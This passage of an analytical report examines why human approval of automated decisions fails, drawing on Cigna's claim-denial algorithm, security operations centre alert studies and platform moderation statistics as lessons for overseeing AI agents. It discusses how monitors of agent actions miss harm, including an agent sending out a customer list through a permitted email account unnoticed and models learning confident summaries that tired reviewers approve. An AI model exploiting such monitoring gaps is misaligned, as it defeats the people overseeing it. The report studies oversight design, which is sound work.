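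If the account is right, this is a case of rubber-stamping, because the doctors refused payment by approving the algorithm's output. According to former employees, the doctors didn't open the files, so the average of 1.2 seconds per case wasn't time spent looking at them. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims.

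The doctors were unlikely to hear about most of their mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings. The reporting doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Even if the matching rule were right most of the time, just as most agent actions are safe, the doctors' signatures would add no check on the cases where it was wrong.

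Patients sued in California later in 2023. Cigna argued that it had met its health plans' requirement that a medical director make the decision, because its doctors used the algorithm. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed some claims but let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. At that stage he was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible.

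In August 2026, the case was still over a year from trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked to extend the deadline for the patients' request to sue as a class to 29 October 2026, with arguments over it continuing into March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

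### Is human approval worth keeping?

Mitchell and colleagues blame rubber-stamping on the way companies design and deploy agents. In their view, people who oversee automated systems for long periods lose the skills and awareness that oversight needs, a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. Poor approvals may also make later agents harder to oversee. If a developer trains its models on user approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

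Their proposed remedies include asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, breaks, job rotation and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They reject the reply that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to read while an agent asks for permission to act. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

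The paper bases its argument on other research, which supports some steps better than others. Anthropic's figures fit the claim that approval gets worse within a session, but they don't measure lasting loss of skill. The paper's evidence for that loss comes from studies of other AI use, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. The contrast between Yan's results and Anthropic's is at least consistent with the view that design matters, since the people who did well had clear prompts and no competing task.

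Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that repeated approval can be a good safeguard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Brandwine predicts that people repeatedly asked to approve agent actions will do a good job at first but soon do a poor one. The explanation is "normalisation of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become standard practice. Brandwine's example is a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones.

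Amazon's alternative is to hold a person responsible for what an agent does without requiring them to approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent's script causes an outage, whoever deployed it is responsible for the damage. Prevention relies on fixed limits on destructive actions and narrow permissions for each task.

Brandwine speaks from experience and offers no measurements. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after an AI-related outage. This is compatible with Brandwine's view if Amazon reserves these reviews for a limited number of consequential changes.

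Defenders of human approval argue that a named person can be held accountable and often has information the software lacks. Auto mode's errors support the second point, since most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because auto mode misjudged what the user had authorised. The user knows best what they authorised, but they can only catch these errors if they read the approval prompt.

The accountability argument for human review is weaker when the reviewer has no real chance to judge. A named Cigna doctor signed van Terheyden's denial letter, but the signature didn't protect van Terheyden. IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can become "liability laundering", though it supports human accountability throughout the development of AI. Naming a responsible person is more useful if that person chose the agent's permissions and could have set them differently.

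*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Organisations would relax these requirements as an agent proved reliable. This seems the most defensible position on the current evidence, though an agent can appear reliable because the people approving its actions missed its mistakes.

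### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts rubber-stamping in decisions about people. Article 22 gives individuals the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under official guidelines on the article, a company can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) explains. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the person responsible must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

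AEPD adds that a reviewer needs suitable training, enough information and time for each case, freedom from pressure to agree, and a chance to intervene before the decision takes effect. The Dutch regulator published similar guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A European insurer that worked as former employees say Cigna did would probably fail these tests, because the doctors' signatures had no influence on the result.

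A human signature at the end may not help if an earlier automated step has already determined the outcome. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that generating a score about a person can itself be an automated decision when another company's decision depends heavily on that score.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers must design systems the Act classes as high-risk, the only ones the article covers, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must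 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must also give overseers sufficient training, authority and support, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. These provisions address several causes of rubber-stamping, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

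Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending law, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The GDPR rules remain in force, and proposals to amend them were still under negotiation in August 2026.

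Much of what agents do falls outside both provisions. An agent that rejects job applicants could fall under Article 22 now and Article 14 from December 2027. A coding agent that deletes its company's backups would normally fall under neither, so the company decides whether someone must approve the command and how carefully they must check it.

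## What security operations centres show

Security operations centres (SOCs) were handling large volumes of automated alerts long before companies ran AI agents, and a few have let researchers measure the results. Their work resembles reviewing agent actions, because a small team has to find rare, serious events among many harmless ones.

### From detection rule to investigation

A SOC's work begins with detection rules. One rule might raise an alert when a machine contacts 250 others within five seconds, since an intruder who has taken over one machine often searches for more. Vendors supply many rules, and the SOC's staff write others for the network they protect. Software then collects the alerts and activity logs in one place, links those that seem related and ranks them.

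First-tier analysts, who are usually junior, check each alert and either close it or escalate it. More experienced analysts in the second and third tiers investigate the escalated alerts and decide how to respond. Many SOCs have playbooks that set out the steps for handling each kind of alert.

Some organisations hire an outside firm to run their SOC. A lead analyst at one such firm told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to block anything on their networks. Analysts in this position may report almost everything suspicious to customers, because a missed attack could bring a fine or make the analysts look incompetent.

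For agents, the monitor replaces the detection rules and the reviewer does the job of the first-tier analyst. Both the analyst and the reviewer need to know what is normal in their organisation. But a SOC analyst mostly sees traces left by an unknown person, such as network addresses and packet counts, whereas an agent reviewer can often read the whole trajectory and ask the user what they wanted. SOC alerts also tend to concern past events, so the analyst's work resembles audit more than approval.

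The design of the rules strongly affects the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that looked for general signs of malicious behaviour also added work, although security teams believe such rules catch more attacks. One SOC applied the study's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

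### Four years of alerts at one research centre

The most detailed public measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a SOC of nine people. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of them from the same period as the alerts.

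Until August 2020, the tool raised an average of about 134,700 alerts a day. NCSA then introduced a system that automatically blocks the source of certain alerts, and from December 2020 the average was about 25,000. Blocking probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the team had also improved its rules and a wave of scanning by infected devices had inflated the earlier figure.

The system handled 45% of the later alerts without human involvement, which left about 13,800 a day, close to the roughly 10,000 daily flags in the running example. With the reading time and working hours assumed in that example, nine analysts could read 648 alerts a day, less than 5% of those left. Yang and colleagues don't report how many alerts the analysts opened, but the analysts can't have examined most of them one by one.

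The researchers sorted the alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger (a correct alert on legitimate activity) | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About 1 alert in 13,000 was linked to a successful attack, a much lower precision than the 1 in 1,000 of the running example. However, these 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. Without that attack, the share would have been about 1 in a million. Because the number of alerts per attack varies so much, the share gives little idea of how hard an attack is to find. It may be more useful to know that the team had three successful attacks to find in 578 days.

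The low precision also depends on counting alerts about failed attacks as noise. Those alerts were correct, and counting them as such would raise precision to at least 27%. But about 97% of them concerned automated scanning, which the system had already blocked, so analysts had nothing to do about them.

More than nine in ten benign triggers had one of three causes: security firms that NCSA had hired to test its defences, failures in the logging system, and partners' websites hosted on NCSA machines. A few well-chosen exceptions could therefore have removed nearly half of all alerts. Finding these exceptions took the researchers and two SOC analysts a lot of manual work, because NCSA had not documented many of the legitimate activities. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that an SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

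Automatic blocking also caught legitimate activity. The system was meant to act only on high-confidence patterns, yet about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Blocking a hired tester's scan does little damage, but a system that blocked agents' actions with the same error rate could interrupt a lot of useful work.

NCSA is a single organisation with an unusually open network, which researchers around the world use. A company with a stricter firewall might see fewer attempted attacks. The data also left out alerts from individual computers and commercial security tools, so the SOC's full load was higher.

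### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study, "99% False Positives", comes from a lead analyst's estimate for one British security firm, where the team still had to look at every alarm.

Of the 20 practitioners who answered the study's survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. One practitioner reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. Both figures are far higher than NCSA's 0.01%, partly because they cover only alerts that someone investigated and probably include threats that did no damage.

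Benign triggers were the largest group of alerts in the NCSA data, which fits the study's conclusion that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. But more than a quarter of NCSA's alerts concerned real attackers, so the data doesn't support the 99% figure as a measure of faulty detection.

Analysts often need knowledge about the business to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another noticed that a customer's traffic had stopped on a Friday, which turned out to be a day off there.

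### Attacks that never reached the queue

The network monitor raised alerts for seven of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA in the period with alert data. Yang and colleagues found the alerts for five of them. The log entries for the other two were missing, so they relied on incident reports that mention alerts.

The remaining four attacks triggered no relevant alerts. In two of them, an intruder used a stolen account, once to take more login details and once to send phishing emails. The account owners or other users noticed both. The SOC learned of the other two, a data leak and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, through channels such as a mailing list for network administrators.

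The queue held no network alerts for these four, so more analysts or better attention would not have caught them there. Someone who logs in with a valid account and copies a small amount of data looks much like an ordinary user. Similarly, an agent that sends a customer list through an email account it is allowed to use may appear to be doing its job.

Detecting 7 of 11 attacks is a rate of 64%, but with so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. It could also be lower than it appears, since the reports cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

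Even when the monitor did react, it mostly reacted to what intruders did after they had broken in. But the SOC has learned from some of its misses, and after the mining case it wrote a rule for that behaviour. When an insider later started mining Bitcoin, the rule raised a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The SOC still detected the mining through its monitoring tool, so a specific alert can evidently stand out in a very large queue.

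Yang and colleagues suggest using this to rank alerts. The three successful attacks they could test all involved unusually rare combinations of alerts. This is promising, but they worked with hindsight and don't report how many harmless machines a SOC would have to check to find the three attacks.

### Alerts that fired and had to wait

One of those three attacks went unanswered for a long time, even though it was very conspicuous. In November 2021, an intruder found an account with no password on an NCSA database server.

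The intruder connected to the server at 3:42 in the morning. At 3:44 the intruder downloaded three files, and the first alert came when the server began scanning other machines. By 7:11 the server had triggered 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour period. An analyst then recognised the attack and cut the server off. The intruder had been able to use the server to scan outside networks and guess passwords for almost three and a half hours.

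The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer staff at night. Among attacks with recorded times, more began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Agents also work through the night, so an organisation that reviews flags only in office hours can expect similar delays.

At the American retailer Target, the delay did much more harm. In 2013, attackers planted malware on its network to steal customers' card details. Bloomberg, whose account Alahmadi and colleagues retell, reported that they took 40 million card numbers. A $1.6 million tool that Target had installed a few months before detected the malware. A SOC team in Bangalore saw the alarm and escalated it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

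The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this common, because frequent false alarms make SOC staff fear that automatic responses will disrupt the business. They suggest the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alarm, but the published account doesn't establish this. The team could also have been overloaded or have misjudged the alarm.

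The first reviewers at Target escalated the case, as a first tier is supposed to do. The case would have counted as a success in a study that measured only whether reviewers escalate harmful cases.

### Investigation takes more people than triage

Escalated cases can occupy several people for a long time. Among 107 NCSA attack reports that named the analysts involved, Yang and colleagues found that 70 listed two or more. Some investigations needed six or seven people, including network administrators at other institutions.

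For the 28 attacks with usable dates, investigations lasted 53 days on average, and the longest took 253. These figures measure elapsed time rather than hours worked. Even so, an organisation that staffs for five minutes per flag will run short of reviewers as soon as one flag turns out to be real.

Long investigations don't always produce an answer. Analysts established how the intruder got in for 178 of the 227 attacks. One obstacle was that the monitoring tool reduced the volume of alerts by merging many scanning alerts into one, which discarded the list of targeted machines. The detailed connection logs could supply that list, but NCSA kept them for only two years. Grouping flags from agents would risk losing evidence in the same way unless the organisation also kept the underlying trajectories.

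### How accurately first-tier analysts judge

*‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) tested how often analysts dismiss a real attack after opening the alert, which the NCSA study doesn't measure. Ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven each judged 80 alerts from a set of 200. Most of the alerts came from a customer's network, and 22 came from attacks the researchers had replayed in a copy of the SOC's working environment.

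Five analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a four-stage process, checking whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, how the affected machine normally behaved, and whether there was evidence of an attack. A second-tier analyst judged 50 of the alerts, including all those from the replayed attacks.

| | Usual method | Four-stage process |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that deserved it | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
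| Closed alerts that didn't deserve escalation | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All verdicts correct | 82% | 92% |
| Escalated alerts with no reference verdict | 15 of 300 (5%) | 25 of 300 (8%) |

Analysts using their own methods often dismissed an alert after a single check. One closed an alert about a hacker's remote-control software because the connection contained only ten packets, below a threshold of 50. The SOC used that threshold to detect password guessing, which had nothing to do with this alert. The process made such mistakes less likely by directing analysts to further evidence.

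The improvement may have come with more false alarms. None of the alerts in the last row of the table came from a replayed attack, so most of the ten additional escalations in that row may have been mistaken, though nobody checked.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The researchers assigned analysts by hiring batch instead of at random, and the group with the process received extra training. The second-tier analyst who drafted the process also appears to have supplied the reference verdicts, which could favour analysts who followed it. The researchers didn't measure whether the process took longer, which matters to a team that can't read all its alerts.

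### Right answers without the right reasons

An analyst can also reach the correct verdict without understanding the alert. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six past cases from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and explain why.

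The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right (83%) but gave a correct explanation for only 22. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts got 19 of 24 verdicts right.

Results varied greatly between cases. Everyone recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight people explained it correctly. Eleven correctly dismissed alerts caused by software developers' normal traffic, but only one could explain them. Some participants confirmed that they had judged by what felt normal.

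A poor explanation doesn't prove that an analyst was guessing. People may recognise a familiar pattern without being able to put it into words, especially with five minutes per case. The standard for explanations was also high, and answers that only repeated the name of the alert did not meet it. But an attack that resembles routine work may easily mislead an analyst who relies on familiarity, and a colleague who takes over the case needs to know the reason for the verdict.

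Participants often complained of missing information, although almost everything they wanted was in the logs or the database of company equipment. The best performers compared several sources and looked for related events. Confidence was not a reliable sign of good performance, since one of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and was very sure of the answers. The complaints about missing information suggest that adding more of an agent's trajectory to a request may not help unless the reviewer can quickly find the relevant part.

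In these two studies, analysts working in their usual way missed between a fifth and a third of the real threats they examined. Attacks were far more common than in daily work, making up at least 11% of the alerts in Eindhoven and a third of the cases in the later study. The participants also knew researchers were testing them. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the miss rate in a real queue could well be higher.

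### SOC workloads in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys suggest that the volume of alerts remains a problem. SANS, an institute that trains security professionals, surveys them every year. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives are still the leading operational burden and that complaints about them have surged. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a SANS finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts, and adds that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

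Executives and practitioners see the causes differently. In a SANS (2026) survey of 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives, executives most often ranked a lack of visibility across the organisation as the top obstacle (24%), while practitioners pointed to a shortage of skilled staff. An executive who blames poor visibility may buy more monitoring, which would lengthen the queue of alerts unless the company also hired people to review them.

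The most striking figures come from companies that sell tools for handling alerts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey paid for by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for this work. The average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, and investigated 37% of the alerts. These averages imply about 229 investigations per person per day, or about one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Unless a few very large organisations distort the averages, many of these investigations must be brief glances or automated checks.

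The SANS surveys deserve some caution too, because security vendors sponsor them and respondents choose to take part. They are better evidence of what SOC staff find difficult than of how many attacks those staff miss.

Academic research has only partly filled this gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* covers 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026, but focuses on AI methods for filtering, ranking and connecting alerts. Moosmann and colleagues searched for research on how analysts explain their decisions and identified 55 papers with user studies. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and only seven had participants do a practical exercise. SOCs may struggle to supply better data, since SANS (2025) found that 69% still compile their performance figures entirely or mostly by hand.

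## What content moderation shows

Content moderation is the largest ongoing example of people checking items that machines have flagged. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest social media companies to report on their moderation twice a year, while security teams rarely publish how well their analysts judge alerts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and the company removes less than 1% of them.

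### From post to decision

On Facebook, matching software compares posts with text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes the copies. AI classifiers assess material that Meta hasn't seen before. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a classifier can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Users also report posts, and software resolves some of those reports without human review.

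The remaining cases go into a queue, which Meta ranks by severity, how quickly users are sharing the post and how likely it is to break the rules. Before Meta introduced this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many about minor or harmless posts. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares the queue to triage in an emergency room. Reach matters because a post does its damage by being seen, so an hour's delay for a post that is spreading can be worse than a month's delay for one that nobody opens.

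The reviewer decides whether the post breaks a rule and records which one, and Meta trains its classifiers on these labels. An author can appeal a removal, and a user who reported a post can appeal a decision to leave it up. Users who lose an appeal can take some disputes to an independent body. Meta also audits random samples of the decisions its reviewers and software make.

### How much people decide

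In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of user content from Facebook in the EU, excluding adverts, Marketplace listings and whole accounts. Software made 81% of these removals, but that share varied greatly from one content rule to another.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
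| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%, so a platform's overall figure partly reflects how much spam it attracts. People still make most removals for bullying and threats, where the meaning of a sentence often depends on who is writing to whom.

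TikTok relies on software even more. For the first half of 2026, it reported about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them without human review, and 3,738 moderators covering the EU (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). That leaves about 6.1 million removals that involved a person, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. With six productive hours a day, that would be about one removal every half hour.

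Moderators almost certainly don't spend half an hour on each video. The published figures don't include the posts they reviewed and left up. If each decision took 30 seconds, a moderator would make 720 a day and remove less than 2% of the posts. If each took five minutes, a moderator would make 72 a day and remove about 18%. The published figures are consistent with both cases, so they can't be used to work out how long a decision takes or how precise the flags sent to moderators are.

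The EU's public database has the same gap. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, and that the Commission collects these statements. A decision to leave a post alone produces no statement, so the database doesn't record it.

Facebook's workload per reviewer is even harder to calculate. In mid-2025, Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages, but they also work on Instagram. About 5,200 of them cover Spanish or Portuguese, and Meta has teams for those languages that review content from around the world. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language.

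YouTube's moderators could not watch everything that users upload. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts YouTube's moderation workforce at the equivalent of more than 8,600 full-time staff worldwide. Users upload over 500 hours of video every minute. If all 8,600 watched at normal speed for six hours a day, five days a week, they would see about 5% of the new video.

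Meta publishes a nearly complete count for one small part of its work. EU users can send a legal notice about content they believe is illegal, and people review every notice except duplicates, which get the earlier decision. Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users in the first half of 2025, and 19% led Meta to remove or restrict something. That share is much higher than in the running example, where 0.1% of flags are correct, so rarity should cause far fewer misses among these notices.

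Meta also received 401 notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities have recognised for their expertise, and 79% of these led to a removal. That figure excludes another 339 trusted-flagger reports that led to no removal, because a technical fault kept Meta from recording whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. If all 339 concerned Facebook, the share would be 43%, still more than twice the rate for ordinary users.

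### Four error rates for one company

In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It has since begun to publish a measured figure, precision, which is the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people estimate this share by re-judging a sample of that content. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92%, respectively, for the end of the first half of 2026.

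Roughly one removal in ten was therefore still a mistake, which is at the low end of the January 2025 estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Both figures can be true because the precision figure is global, and because a company that removes fewer posts makes fewer mistakes even if the same share of its removals is wrong.

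The monitor in the running example has a precision far below 90%, partly because harmful agent actions are much rarer in that example than rule-breaking posts are on Meta's platforms. Even if Meta removed only 1 post in 1,000, correctly removed posts would be 90 times as common at 90% precision as harmful actions are in the example.

Other measures of Meta's errors give very different results.

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
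|---|---|---|
| Audit of removals, Facebook, worldwide, 2026 | About 9% wrong | A sample of removed content |
| Automated decisions later reversed, Facebook and Instagram, EU, 2025 | 4.1% | All automated decisions, but only the errors that somebody corrected |
| Appeals against removals, Facebook, EU, 2025 | 35% restored | Removals that users contested, about one in ten |
| Rulings by outside bodies, Facebook, EU, 2025 | 60% reversed | 491 disputes |

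The audit is the best guide to wrongful removals because Meta samples the cases, whereas users choose which removals to appeal and presumably contest the ones that look most wrong. In the first half of 2025, sellers and other content owners in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated decisions. Google reversed 71% of the decisions whose appeals it closed, but less than 0.05% of all automated decisions on Google Shopping. Neither percentage is the error rate, because the content owners chose which decisions to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, but for the same reason, that total can't show how often platforms are wrong.

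The success of an appeal also depends on whether software or a person made the original decision, and on who reviews the appeal. On Facebook, 55% of appeals against nudity removals succeeded, and software had made nearly all of those removals. For violence and incitement, where people make most of the decisions, 16% succeeded. The software may have made more mistakes, reviewers may hesitate to overrule a colleague, or the rules on threats may leave more room to defend the original decision.

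The share of automated removals that Meta later reversed ranged from 5.9% for content in Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. Meta had 13 reviewers for Slovenian and one for Maltese, but Spanish had more than 3,000 reviewers and a rate of 20.6%, so a large team doesn't guarantee a low rate. A low rate can mean that the software made few mistakes or that people corrected few of them. The rate also depends on access to appeals, and Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's provisional view that Meta's channels for challenging its decisions fall short of the law.

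None of these figures measures the accuracy of human reviewers alone. The DSA requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated systems, and Meta's precision figure combines decisions by people and software. Meta audits its reviewers' decisions, but its DSA report doesn't include an accuracy score for those decisions.

### Harm that nobody appeals

Appeals reveal wrongful removals much more readily than missed harm, because someone whose harmless post is removed knows about it and has a reason to complain, while someone whose harmful post stays up has every reason to keep quiet. Reviewers of agent actions get similarly one-sided feedback.

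The EU's rules partly correct this by letting people who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025 and removed the content in about 10% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, also accepts disputes about content left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). But someone first has to see the post, recognise the harm and report it. Members of a private group who enjoy a hateful post are unlikely to report it.

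Platforms used to emphasise a different figure, the share of removed content that their systems found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) put this proactive rate at over 97% for hate speech, but acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company missed. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites internal documents in which Facebook researchers estimated that the company acted on 3% to 5% of hate speech.

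Facebook disputed that the documents showed most hate speech going unaddressed, but the two figures can both be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 97.5% (39 of 40), and the sensitivity is 4% (40 of 1,000). A company could mislead its managers in the same way by reporting the share of confirmed agent incidents that its monitor caught first.

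### Sampling what people saw

To estimate missed harm, platforms draw a random sample of views and have reviewers judge what users saw. The share of views that went to rule-breaking content is called its prevalence, which Facebook (2019) compares to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Because the sample consists of views, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once.

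Facebook lists four ways in which users come to see harmful content:

1. Someone detects or reports it, but only after people have seen it.
2. People see it while it waits for review.
3. A reviewer or a classifier examines it and wrongly leaves it up.
4. Nobody detects or reports it.

Prevalence combines all four. The second depends on the audit budget and the third partly on reviewers' judgement. More reviewers would not help with the fourth unless they also searched outside the queue. Low prevalence is therefore a good sign for the whole system but only weak evidence of how well its reviewers perform.

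YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which excludes spam. Google's *Transparency Report* shows it falling from 0.63–0.72% of views in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024, then rising to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2025. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025 because videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean moderation got worse.

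Prevalence also doesn't measure the share of harm a platform prevents. Two platforms could both have a prevalence of 0.1% even if one prevents 90% of potential views of harmful material and the other prevents 10%, provided that users of the first try to post much more of it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to estimate how many views the removed posts would have received.

Rare violations create another difficulty, because the people or models labelling the sample make mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeller's sensitivity and f the labeller's false-positive rate. Then:

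measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If 0.1% of views are harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured prevalence is nearly double the true figure. Missing 10% of the harmful views would lower the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling mainly to avoid false positives.

A team that knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

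θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

When harm is as rare as in the running example, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 100 times the true one. If the team estimated the false-positive rate as 0.09%, its corrected estimate would still be 11 times the true rate. An organisation measuring rare agent harm would do better to have experts check every apparent case. When its figures jump, Pinterest similarly sends the cases that most influence the estimate to specialists.

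Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with the user reports that Pinterest had confirmed. A low number of user reports is therefore poor evidence that users aren't seeing harmful content.

### When trained reviewers disagree

All of these measures depend on someone being able to say whether a post breaks the rules, but trained reviewers don't always agree. Pinterest found human review unstable, so it required at least two independent reviewers for each sampled item and a further decision when they disagreed. Meta may also have two people label an item in its precision sample and a third break ties, though it doesn't report how often the first two disagree.

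Having two people review each item, with a third to break ties, can make labels much more accurate. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two will disagree on 18% of items, and the final label will be right about 97% of the time. But reviewers with the same training may misread a rule in the same way, and then a second or third opinion adds much less.

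Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much reviewer training can matter. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. If so, changes in labelling alone raised the estimate by about half. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found that people also disagree about which agent actions are risky.

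### Working conditions

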